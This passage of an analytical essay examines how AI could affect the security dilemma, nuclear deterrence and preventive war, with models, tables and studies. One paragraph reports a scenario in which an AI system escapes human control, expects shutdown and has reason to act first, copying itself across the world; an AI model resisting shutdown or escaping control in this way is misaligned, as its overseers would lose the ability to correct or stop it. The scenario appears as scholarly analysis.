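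One proposal is to make military AI recognizable on purpose. Armed forces could run it on separate networks and distinct hardware, or build in technical marks that civilian models lack, and a "cartel" of leading states and companies could enforce these standards. The history of Soviet missiles suggests a weakness in this plan. The Soviet Union put missiles in silos to protect them from attack, which also made them look different from space rockets. A state that wants to hide military AI has no similar reason to mark it, and marks on some systems would not show that it has no unmarked ones.

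In their earlier article, Vaynman and Volpe suggested regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess. They admitted that states could then respond only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for many military uses, but such rules are a poor safeguard against an event that could destroy civilization.

Verification therefore has several unsolved problems. Inspectors would need to know that they had found all the important chips, work out what those chips had computed without themselves seeing the model, and get some assurance about what the owner would do after they left. Researchers have proposed technical ways to protect secrets during verification, but in September 2025 Vaynman and Volpe still thought effective checks would probably require access to algorithms, training data and plans for using the model.

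### Four components of a project

The most common error in judging a protective tool is to rely on its owner's stated purpose. When the British leader Ramsay MacDonald explained his country's naval disarmament policy to the Japanese, he said that "Nobody wanted Japan to be insecure." Jervis observes that the problem was the consequences of British policy, not British desires. For each part of a project to secure civilization, an assessor should ask what a hostile owner could do with it and whether outsiders would notice in time.

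The table places four possible components in Jervis's worlds. The placements are rough, and some would change as the technology improved.

| Component | Which side has the advantage | Can outsiders tell its use? | Jervis's world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine and detection capacity | Attack, until vaccines arrive quickly | Mostly, if the owner shares it | No dilemma, but aggression may succeed |
| Automated software repair | Defense, once repair is nearly complete | Only in part | Dilemma, but all may be safe |
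| Worldwide monitoring of laboratories and computing | Attack, for whoever holds the data | No | Doubly dangerous |
| Reserve of superior AI | Attack, for its owner | No | Doubly dangerous |

**Vaccine and detection capacity.** A vaccine factory alone is weak evidence of a country's intentions, because biological weapons and peaceful research use much the same microbes and equipment. The number of doses and where they are stored are better evidence. If a country of 50 million people secretly makes 50 million doses against a virus that nobody has reported, its neighbors should worry that it may be planning to release the virus. An attack would make much less sense if the country published the formula and stored 500 million doses in depots around the world. Systems that detect outbreaks are even less worrying, since they resemble the warning systems that Jervis considered defensive. In the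 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller makes a similar point about protecting AI infrastructure, where many measures that help a country withstand an attack pose little or no threat to others.

**Automated software repair.** AI that finds flaws in order to repair them can also find flaws to exploit. If a project finds 1,000 flaws and publishes repairs for 950, a foreign government can see those repairs but has to guess at the 50 flaws withheld. The project could let others use the same tool to look for withheld flaws, though this would also help criminals. Until most systems have the repairs, attackers may keep the advantage, which would put this component in the doubly dangerous world.

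A worldwide monitoring system would collect information inside other countries, whereas a border radar only detects what is approaching. Its records would also serve as a list of targets. Suppose a rival has ten major data centers and a coalition knows where six are. A surprise attack on those six would leave four running. Once monitoring reveals the other four, the coalition could hope to destroy all ten. The coalition could reduce its advantage by sharing the records with every government, but every government would then have the list of targets.

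Monitoring can also calm fears. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. They also recognized that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which gave Moscow less reason to attack. Vaynman and Volpe explain that the inspections were acceptable partly because they revealed little about West Germany's other forces. Inspectors of computing and biology would learn much more, so the inspected country would take a greater risk to provide the same reassurance.

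**A reserve of superior AI.** To stop misuse anywhere, a reserve would need to be able to enter well-defended foreign networks and disable the systems there, probably before their owners could react. A government that wanted to dominate the world would need much the same abilities. Outsiders could see the reserve's buildings and power supply, but these might look the same whether the AI was waiting for an emergency or preparing an attack. A reserve that also blocked retaliation would free its owner to attack, as the German forts were supposed to do for Germany.

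The owner could reassure others by leaving the reserve open to attack, but someone planning a catastrophe could then disable it first. Mueller notes more generally that a state cannot maximize both the protection that deters attack and the vulnerability that reassures its rivals.

Outsiders can at least partly see who controls the reserve. Jervis observes that most major campaigns of expansion had one dominant nation behind them, while coalitions of near equals usually defended what they had, because the victors would quarrel over any gains. A reserve that several comparable powers had to agree to use would therefore be less alarming than one under a single government. Shared control would be much less reassuring if one member could copy the AI and run it without the others' agreement.

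## How to judge whether mutual vulnerability will hold

A reserve of superior AI would alarm other nuclear powers most if it could take away their ability to retaliate. Theorists call the major powers' shared exposure to retaliation mutual vulnerability, and many think it makes the security dilemma between nuclear powers much milder. An assessor has to judge how far they are right and whether AI could end mutual vulnerability.

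### The theory of the nuclear revolution

The American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1946 that the chief purpose of his country's military had so far been to win wars, but that from now on "its chief purpose must be to avert them" (quoted by the Modern War Institute at West Point). Jervis developed the idea most fully in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), starting from the premise that "No one can win an all-out nuclear war" (quoted in Green, *The Revolution That Failed*, 2020).

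The power of nuclear weapons only partly explains why they create mutual vulnerability. James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, follows the economist Thomas Schelling in stressing that a state can use these weapons against an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. A state that is losing on the battlefield can therefore still ruin the winner.

This makes trying to conquer a nuclear power futile. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a country would have needed a strong ally to survive a great power's attack, but nuclear weapons now make North Korea quite safe from invasion.

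Small shifts in forces also matter little. Suppose 50 warheads are enough to ruin A, and B would have 400 left after A's first strike. If A buys new missiles that cut this to 350, B still has seven times what it needs and no reason to respond. Both states can also be safe at once, because B's ability to retaliate doesn't reduce A's. Two states that want only security could then stop arming, and the dilemma should weaken.

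Mutually vulnerable states could still quarrel. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome may then prevail even if it is weaker.

### Why defending people becomes the threatening act

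A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. The United States keeps missiles in hardened silos, on submarines and on bombers. Russia and China do the same and also carry missiles on large trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone. These forces keep a country safe by leaving its rival's people exposed to retaliation, so anything that shields those people makes the country less safe.

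Suppose A and B have 300 warheads each, and A builds a missile defense that stops 90 percent of incoming warheads. If B attacks first with all 300, 30 get through and A is still ruined. But if A strikes first and destroys 95 percent of B's arsenal, B has 15 warheads left, and only one or two get through. The defense helps A far more if A strikes first than if it is attacked, so B will worry about a first strike whatever A's reasons for building the defense.

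The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this reasoning in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting missile defenses. After the United States left the treaty in 2002, Russia worked on ways to deliver warheads that no missile defense could stop, including Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. For the same reason, a civilizational security project could worry outsiders if it reserved its nuclear war shelters and food stocks for its own members.

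### Why the competition continued

The superpowers kept competing after each could reliably retaliate, a point Lieber and Press date to about 1965. If the theory were fully right, the competition should have stopped then. The United States kept developing counterforce weapons, which are meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, and its navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. In 1980 President Carter signed a directive that moved American strategy further toward fighting a nuclear war.

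Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, explain this by arguing that second-strike forces are less secure than the theory assumes. States protect their weapons by hardening or hiding them, but more accurate missiles defeat hardening and better sensors defeat hiding. On this view, states compete because they might actually lose the ability to retaliate, or might take it from a rival. Lieber and Press advised the United States to improve its counterforce weapons.

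Brendan Green puts more weight on what leaders expected. According to the Arms Control Association's review of his book, *The Revolution That Failed*, he argues that leaders saw the nuclear balance as delicate even after the stalemate began. They doubted the stalemate would last and sought advantages they could use as leverage in a crisis or in peacetime. He also thinks they compared how well each country's political system was suited to the contest, which helps explain why the United States negotiated arms control while continuing the arms race. If he is right, a state that is safe today may still arm because it might not be safe in 20 years.

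In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, a review of Lieber and Press's later book of the same title, Craig and Amadae (2021) defend the theory. They point out that military planners prepared to win a nuclear war, but political leaders backed away from one. In the crises over Berlin and Cuba, the United States made concessions even though it had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. They also argue that a policy isn't necessarily rational just because it lasted. Washington refused to recognize communist China for 30 years, a policy most historians now consider a mistake.

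Critics of the theory often note that countries have attacked nuclear powers, as when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973 and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Craig and Amadae reply that the theory concerns major wars between nuclear powers, and there have been none.

They accept, for the sake of argument, that the United States may soon be able to disarm a large rival. But they argue that nobody could call the choice to pursue that ability defensive, since neither Russia nor China was seeking an arsenal that could defeat America's. Other critics dispute the technical claim. In *Correspondence* (2019), an exchange with Lieber and Press, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid reason to think American submarines are becoming vulnerable.

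The record is strong evidence against the prediction that nuclear powers would stop arms racing, but almost no evidence against the claim that they cannot safely conquer one another. China's recent buildup does not settle the argument, because it fits two earlier predictions that both describe a security dilemma. Lieber and Press had predicted that China would work to make its arsenal harder to destroy, and Craig and Amadae had predicted that it would respond to American counterforce. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, Lieber and Press (2023) expected China to go from about 350 deliverable warheads to 700 within a few years, and the Pentagon projected at least 1,500 by 2035.

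### How many warheads survive

Whether an arsenal can retaliate depends on what remains after the best attack a rival could make. An attack that destroys 95 percent of 300 warheads leaves 15, and one that destroys 99 percent leaves three. Even if each warhead independently has a 99.9 percent chance of being destroyed, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 percent.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average survivors out of 300 | Chance at least one of 300 survives | Chance at least one of 30 survives |
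|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | Over 99.9% | 79% |
| 99% | 3 | 95% | 26% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 26% | 3% |

To be 99 percent sure of destroying all 300 weapons, the attacker would need about a 99.997 percent chance of destroying each one. A small arsenal is much easier to eliminate, so a judgment about Russia's arsenal may not hold for North Korea's.

In practice, the outcomes are not independent. Suppose the 300 warheads sit on three submarines that carry 100 each, and the attacker has a 99.9 percent chance of sinking each submarine. The average number of survivors is still 0.3, but the chance that any survive falls from 26 percent to about 0.3 percent. If any do survive, there will be at least 100 of them.

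Damage to command systems can disable a whole arsenal at once. If 15 warheads survive an attack, retaliation is almost certain as long as someone can order it. If the attack also has a 30 percent chance of cutting every link between the government and its forces, retaliation is only 70 percent likely. To get the same result by destroying weapons alone, the attacker would need about a 99.6 percent chance of destroying each weapon in the arsenal.

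Backups restore much of the lost security. If a backup works 90 percent of the time when the main system fails, the chance of no retaliation in this example falls from 30 percent to 3 percent. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may order the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

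A single failure can also undermine many of the attacker's strikes at once if its 99.9 percent estimate depends on one set of sensors. If there is a 10 percent chance that decoys have fooled those sensors badly enough for half the warheads to survive, the chance of retaliation rises from 26 percent to 33 percent, and the attacker might face 150 warheads instead of one.

Strategists disagree about how much retaliation is enough to deter. According to *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, optimists think that even a vulnerable arsenal deters well, because a small chance of retaliation may be enough. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. The answer also depends on the attacker's size. In 1959 the British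 prime minister Harold Macmillan told President Eisenhower that eight bombs would finish the United Kingdom.

### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two kinds of military advantage that AI might bring. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals while their nuclear deterrents still worked, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys their infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could remove the deterrents too, perhaps by using AI to find submarines and mobile launchers or to make missile defense nearly perfect. Hendrycks and his coauthors add that superintelligence would speed up all military research and could produce weapons nobody has thought of. The paper shows that disarming a nuclear power is conceivable, but not how likely any of these breakthroughs is.

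Such breakthroughs would have to let an attacker destroy its rival's weapons, stop the rival from ordering their use, or block them in flight. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani examined these requirements in their *Foreign Affairs* article "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" (2025) and in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

Submarines are probably the hardest target. Radar barely penetrates seawater, the ocean is huge and noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide without detecting each other. AI could combine faint evidence from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of wakes. But the attacker would need to find every submarine at the same moment, and one that escaped might carry as many as 200 warheads. The defender could also deploy decoys that play recordings of submarines.

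Mobile launchers are more exposed, because finding a truck in a mass of satellite images is the kind of task AI does well. AI could greatly reduce the area the attacker has to search and bomb. The defender can respond quite cheaply, without equally good AI, by covering roads with netting, building dummy trucks or driving faster.

Missile defense is expensive as well as physically difficult, since decoys often cost much less than the interceptors needed to stop them. Winter-Levy cites an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

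Command systems are the most uncertain part. Some bunkers are 700 metres underground, where AI makes no difference, but a cyberattack might delay orders long enough for other attacks to succeed. However, the attacker could not test its software on the real network, because a test could look like the start of a war.

Fearon concludes that AI is unlikely to end mutual vulnerability. He argues that some obstacles come from missing information, which no amount of intelligence can supply. If a commander chooses a submarine's route by tossing a coin in private, even a superintelligent system could not predict the route. A disarming strike would also involve thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse together. If 5,000 steps each had a 99.99 percent chance of success and all had to work, the strike would succeed only 61 percent of the time. A state that feared such a strike could make it harder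 still by disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, moving submarines into large lakes or smuggling warheads into the attacker's country.

The researcher Edward Geist goes further and argues that some of the problems in finding every weapon are beyond any computer. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding by generating false signals. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes these signals, in Geist's phrase, as the work of a "fog of war machine".

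Rendall and colleagues are less confident that people can predict the limits of superintelligence. They compare human speculation about whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They also object that Fearon seems to discount superintelligence because it is hard to imagine, though something hard to imagine can still be likely. Their argument is a good reason not to put the chance of a disarming breakthrough at zero, but it does not show that one is probable, and it gives governments no particular weapon to prepare for.

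The more practical weakness in Fearon's case is that his countermeasures work only if the defender has time to adopt them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani compare how fast AI produces military advantages with how fast rivals adapt. If AI made a country's launchers easy to find within six months and the country needed three years to build enough decoys, it would be vulnerable for two and a half years. The attacker usually needs time too, because it must build sensors and interceptors, and its rivals can see it building them. But better analysis of images the attacker already collects could take effect much sooner, and its rivals might not notice.

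The danger is therefore greatest for a state with a small arsenal that depends heavily on mobile launchers and faces a rival with a large, sudden lead in AI. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, likewise argues that a large lead could undermine the near-certainty of retaliation. The danger is smallest for a state with many quiet submarines and easy access to the open ocean, such as the United States. For now, Fearon's argument about large arsenals is probably the stronger one, but it depends on governments continuing to adapt.

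Even a secure arsenal protects only what its owner would risk nuclear war to defend. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) expect that a country that lost the AI race could still defend its own territory. But it might lose proxy wars, and with them much of its influence abroad.

### When states fear losing their deterrent

A government that fears being disarmed can act dangerously even if its weapons are perfectly safe. Goldstein and Salib think AI could break deterrence but are unsure that it will, and they worry about what governments would do to prevent it. In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear launch, as far as the public knows, so a government that feared assassination by AI-guided drones might give more people that power. Others might automate retaliation, as the Soviet Union partly did with its Perimeter system. North Korea declared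 in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike automatically if an attack endangered its command system.

Suppose a government believes it faces a 1 percent chance each year of a disarming attack. An automatic launch system would deter the attack but create a 0.3 percent yearly chance of accidental launch, which looks like a good trade. But if the real chance of attack is only 0.1 percent, the system triples the danger of nuclear war. The rival would share much of that danger and might put its own forces on higher alert.

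Actual loss of mutual vulnerability can be dangerous for a different reason. A government may not know that its rival can now disarm it, and so might stand firm in a crisis. A rival could also wrongly believe that it can disarm its opponent. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely in either case, and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. The Modern War Institute adds that uncertainty may drive an arms race but may also make leaders less willing to gamble on a first strike. Fear of losing mutual vulnerability could also tempt a state to attack a rival's AI program before the program succeeds.

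A coalition with a lead in AI could relieve some of this fear by not building ocean sensor networks or large missile defenses, because other countries could see that it had not built them. It would be much harder to prove that it was not using AI to search satellite images for other countries' launchers.

### Actors that deterrence does not reach

Deterrence works only if the defender can find out who attacked, the attacker values something the defender can destroy, and the attack is deliberate. Many of the dangers a civilizational security project would try to prevent fail at least one of these conditions.

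Fearon expects the worst effect of AI on national security to be the spread of weapons of mass destruction to individuals and small groups. If AI let anyone build and release a deadly, highly infectious disease, he writes, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. If one person in 100 million tried each year, and each had a 1 percent chance of success, there would be 80 attempts and about a 55 percent chance of at least one successful attack a year. The threat of retaliation might not deter these people, since some might want to die and others might expect never to be caught, and it can't deter a laboratory accident.

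States that hide behind such groups are easier to deter. If a government would gain 10 from an anonymous attack but lose 100 if its victims traced the attack and retaliated, it should hold back once it thinks the chance of being traced is above 10 percent. Better tracing would therefore deter more governments. Blaming the wrong attacker would be very dangerous, though, because a terrorist group could try to make its attack look like the work of a nuclear power.

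Rendall and colleagues suggest that an AI system that escaped human control could enter a security dilemma with its makers before it became superintelligent. People might fear that it would gain the advantage, and it might expect them to shut it down, so each could have a reason to act first. Nuclear weapons would be of little use to people if the system had copied itself across the world.

Mutual vulnerability is also dangerous in itself. If the chance of nuclear war is 0.5 percent a year, the chance over a century is about 39 percent, which does not meet Ord's definition of existential security. And as long as nuclear powers can retaliate, a coalition cannot safely force its way into their laboratories to stop a lone attacker, so it would need their permission. Fearon thinks the United States and China could share an interest in keeping these weapons from terrorists, which would give them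 a reason to agree. But he expects such cooperation to be extremely difficult because the same AI has so many valuable uses.

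## How to judge the pressure to strike during a power shift

A nuclear arsenal protects its owner only while it can survive an attack. A government that expects to lose that protection may prefer to fight while it still has it. An assessor therefore has to ask who will hold power in five years as well as who holds it now.

A state starts a pre-emptive war because it thinks an enemy is about to attack, and a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a pre-emptive war may be legal, while a merely preventive one usually isn't. The remedies differ too. Pulling troops back from a border can calm a government that fears an attack next week, but does little to calm one that fears how the balance of power will look in ten years.

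Writers on AI often fail to distinguish preemptive attacks from preventive ones. Katzke and Futerman call an attack on unfinished American AI infrastructure "preemptive", but it would be preventive, because the attacker would be acting on a fear of future American power.

In *Causes of War* (1999), Van Evera distinguishes a window of opportunity, which is a fading chance to attack, from a window of vulnerability, which is a growing exposure to attack. The same shift can open both. In 1941 Japanese naval planners put their fleet at about 70 percent of American strength and expected the figure to fall to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. An American oil embargo was also draining Japan's fuel. Japan faced both windows, so it attacked a country with a far larger economy. Mueller cites this as a disastrous war begun out of desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders who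 expected a decisive defeat in AI might feel much the same.

### Why the two sides can't strike a bargain

War destroys things that both sides value, so if they agree on who would probably win, they should be able to divide what is in dispute accordingly instead of fighting. James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why they sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is that each side hides or exaggerates its strength. Another is the commitment problem, in which a declining state can't rely on a rising rival to keep its promises once the rival is stronger.

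Robert Powell developed the second answer in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). He showed that a large, rapid shift in power can cause war even if both sides know each other's strength and aims perfectly, so better intelligence and clearer diplomacy would not prevent such a war.

In a simple model, states A and B dispute a prize that is worth 1 per period to whoever controls it. Both value each period at 0.9 times the one before, so permanent control is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. A war would settle control permanently. A is declining but would still win a war today with probability 0.6, so war now is worth 6 to A, minus the cost of fighting.

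If A keeps the peace, B can give it at most the whole prize, worth 1, this period. From the next period on, B will be stronger and will give A only what A could then gain by fighting. This later value can't fall below zero, because A doesn't have to fight. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 plus 0.9 times A's later value.

| Cost of war to A | What A expects later | War now | Peace, at most | A's choice |
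|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its chance of winning falls to 0.55 | 5 | 5.05 | Peace |
| 1 | Its chance of winning falls to 0.3 | 5 | 2.8 | War |
| 5.5 | Its chance of winning falls to 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | Peace |
| 5.5 | B will destroy it, valued at −1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | War |

In the first row, A's later value is 0.55 × 10 − 1 = 4.5, so peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05. In the second row, the later value is only 2. B would promise A more, because war would hurt B too, but A can't rely on the promise. When the cost of war is 1, war becomes A's better choice once A expects its chance of winning to fall below about 0.544.

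The speed of the fall matters as much as its size. If A's chance of winning dropped from 0.6 to 0.3 in six steps of five points each, B could compensate A at every step, so A would never do better by fighting, but the same fall in a single step would bring war. A gradual spread of AI through the economy is therefore much less dangerous than a sudden jump, even if both leave the countries in the same position.

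### What existential fear changes

A war that costs 5.5 would destroy more than half the value of everything in dispute, which crudely represents nuclear war. At that cost, A prefers peace however far its power falls. Even if A ends up with no bargaining power, it will have held the prize for one period, which is worth more than the 0.5 it could expect from fighting.

That conclusion depends on A's later value not falling below zero, which means that A expects to survive its decline. If A believes that B will use its new strength to destroy it, and A values this at −1, peace is worth only 0.1 and war is again the better choice, even though the balance of power and the cost of war are unchanged.

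The last row assumes that losing a war now would be less bad than being destroyed later. If defeat would also mean destruction, war is worth 0.1, the same as peace, and A is indifferent. But if A values destruction at −3 in either case, war is worth −0.7 and peace −1.7. Both options are terrible, but a government can choose a war it expects to regret because war carries a 40 percent chance of destruction, while decline makes destruction certain.

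By the same arithmetic, B can reassure A enough to make peace the better choice without proving itself harmless. If A values later destruction at −1 but sees only an even chance of it, and doesn't expect to be destroyed if it loses a war, peace is worth 0.55 to A and war is worth 0.5. This suggests that, for a civilizational security project, a credible promise that every government will survive may matter more than a promise to share the benefits fairly.

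Existential fear is also easy to exaggerate. Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, observes that if people may imagine any power for AI that physics allows, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. He offers this as a reason to limit what people assume AI can do. The model supports his argument in one respect, since a leader who assigns a bad enough value to the worst outcome can justify almost any war.

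### How often leaders strike

Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) makes the strongest historical case that decline causes war. Copeland argues that great powers at or near the top in military power start major wars when they expect a steep decline they can't reverse. If there are only two great powers, the declining one can attack a rival of nearly equal strength, but if there are more, it has to be much stronger than each of the others before it attacks, because it may end up fighting more than one of them.

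Copeland's main example is Germany in 1914. Russia had begun enlarging its army and was due to finish by 1917. In the spring of 1914, the German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told the foreign secretary that Germany should fight while it could still win. Copeland concludes that German leaders wanted the war when it came, though other historians give more weight to ambition, miscalculation or their allies' quarrels. He also attributes Germany's attack in 1939 to fear of Russian growth, which is harder to accept because Hitler had long wanted to conquer territory in the east.

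Most of Copeland's cases are wars and crises, but a great power is nearly always declining relative to some other state. To learn how dangerous decline is, we also have to count the times when a declining state did not start a war or crisis.

In *Windows of Opportunity* (1984), Richard Ned Lebow found that leaders often let pass a window in which they could attack on good terms. In 1905, for example, Japan had just defeated Russia and a revolution had crippled the Russian government. Germany could have fought France with little fear of a second front, a far better chance than it had in 1914, but it stayed at peace. In *Why Nations Fight* (2010), Lebow examined 94 wars since 1648 and counted security as a motive in only 19 of them, against 62 for standing, the wish for rank and respect. He assigned the motives himself, and fear and pride are hard to separate. Even so, windows seem to be much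 more common than preventive wars.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that power shifts result from governments' decisions, such as the decision to build a weapon. A government can anticipate how its rivals will react. If they can see the program and would go to war to stop it, the government has good reason not to start. Rivals will tolerate a weapon that would change too little to justify a war. War becomes likely when the shift would be large and rivals can't tell whether it has begun.

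A state that would lose 100 if its rival completed a secret weapon, and 20 if it attacked first, should attack once it thinks the chance that a program exists is above 20 percent. At 30 percent, seven out of ten such attacks would hit a country that had no program. Debs and Monteiro use this reasoning to explain the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, where the invaders found no active nuclear program. In the example, inspections would remove the motive to attack if the state trusted them enough to lower its estimate to 10 percent.

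### The debate during the atomic monopoly

The United States had the clearest window of opportunity in modern history between its first atomic test in July 1945 and the Soviet Union's in August 1949. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, suggested soon after the war that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the capacity to make atomic weapons in any country that was not a firm ally. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

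The US government did not attack, in large part because a war would have been difficult and damaging. It had only 13 atomic bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later. A committee of officers reported in May 1949 that a planned atomic offensive against 70 Soviet cities would cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe or, by itself, force a surrender. Many Americans also found the idea of starting a war repugnant.

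Officials also thought they had more time than they did. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

*A "Wasting Asset"* (Trachtenberg, 1988) shows that the argument for preventive war grew louder after America lost its atomic monopoly. America was still far ahead, but its leaders could now see the lead shrinking. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel cooperation for peace. President Truman rejected the idea, and the Air Force suspended a general who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. In 1953 President Eisenhower asked his Secretary of State whether their duty to future generations might require them to start a war at the best moment. His administration formally rejected preventive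 war in late 1954.

American restraint is good evidence that a leading state can let even a very large window of opportunity pass. It is weaker evidence about a state that could win with few losses, because the United States never believed it could. Eisenhower's question matters to anyone planning to protect civilization, because such projects are usually justified by a duty to future generations, and during a window of opportunity that duty can become an argument for war.

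States have attacked weapons programs when the target couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In 1969, when China had a few nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union considered attacking its nuclear facilities but didn't attack.

### The risk of preventive war over AI

The fullest study of whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) could cause such a war is by Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published by RAND. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter, quotes the four variables that they think determine the pressure to attack:

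- how the balance of power is expected to shift
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once it is stronger

All four have counterparts in the model. The first corresponds to the drop from 0.6 to 0.3, and the last to A's belief about what B will do with its strength. The second is more demanding in practice than in the model, because A's war settles the dispute permanently, while an attack on data centers may only delay a program.

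Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios in which preventive pressure might lead to war. They concluded that war is unlikely, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. They kept this conclusion in the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

A state that already has AGI may have more reason to strike than a state about to lose the race to build it, although the losing state seems to have more to fear. Before anyone has AGI, the losing state's leaders have to risk war with a rival that is at least as strong, over a technology that may disappoint them. A state with AGI knows what the technology can do and what it would lose if a second country caught up. It may also be able to attack with fewer losses, if AGI has given it better weapons.

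On this analysis, a coalition that leads in AI and runs a civilizational security project is more likely to attack outsiders than to be attacked by them, though it will naturally worry about being attacked. Its members would probably describe a strike on another country's laboratory as keeping dangerous technology out of careless hands. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage tries to distinguish legitimate enforcement, which responds to violations of well-defined safety and security standards, from a first strike, which arises partly because no such standards exist. The distinction is sound, but it would reassure few outsiders if the coalition had written the standards alone.

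Rendall and colleagues give more reasons to doubt that a state would attack to prevent a rival's success. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might also fail to stop the program, and they find it hard to imagine either leading country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop something that looks harmless. China may have a better option than attack. Mueller suggests that it might let the United States develop AGI first and then steal the results, expecting to use them more effectively.

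### Those who expect more danger

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence could lead to war. They think a threatened rival might gamble that a limited cyber or conventional attack would destroy the leader's advantage without provoking nuclear retaliation. They make exceptions for cases where the rival doesn't understand what is at stake, the project stays secret, or the rival thinks it can win the race itself.

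The third exception is broad. A country that thinks it can catch up has little reason to start a war. Katzke and Futerman also assume that superintelligence would be decisive and that states know this. Burdette and Demelash would agree that the pressure to strike is greatest when leaders hold those beliefs. They differ from Katzke and Futerman mainly over how likely leaders are to hold them and act on them.

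In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates probabilities for a similar scenario, in which the United States is developing superintelligence alone. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that its attacks would delay the American program by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues describe such an outcome as a form of deterrence through preventive sabotage.

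His figures also imply a 42 percent chance of a damaging Chinese attack and about a 17 percent chance of an attack followed by an American refusal to back down. He doesn't calculate these chances himself, and they rest on one researcher's guesses, but the second is high enough to make relying on sabotage look very risky.

Delaney's 42 percent and the RAND study's "low" probability conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different events. Most of the attacks Delaney thinks likely are cyberattacks and covert sabotage, and he considers each step toward missiles and nuclear weapons much less likely. In the RAND study, Burdette and Demelash judge the chance of war, and they are probably right that a deliberate war between nuclear powers is unlikely. Sabotage remains a concern because it requires fewer resources than war and is easier to deny, and it could still escalate if the victim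 misread it or decided to answer with force.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, an abstract reposted by an Argentine defense university, suggests that uncertainty about AI might sharpen the pressure to act, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or how close the danger is. The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* shows how uncertainty in both directions can still raise the expected risk of nuclear war. With no further information, one might think powerful AI as likely to cut that risk tenfold as to raise it tenfold. If the present risk were 0.5 percent a year, the two possibilities would be 0.05 and 5 percent, and their average would be about 2.5 percent, five times the present risk.

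The pressure to strike seems to depend a great deal on what leaders believe about the technology. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage favored more aggressive responses, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. An exercise is only a rough guide to what officials would do with real lives at stake, but the result fits the theory. It also creates a problem for anyone who warns governments about AI because, as Clark points out, telling leaders how powerful AI may become could itself make preventive attack more likely.

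### How long a lead in AI might last

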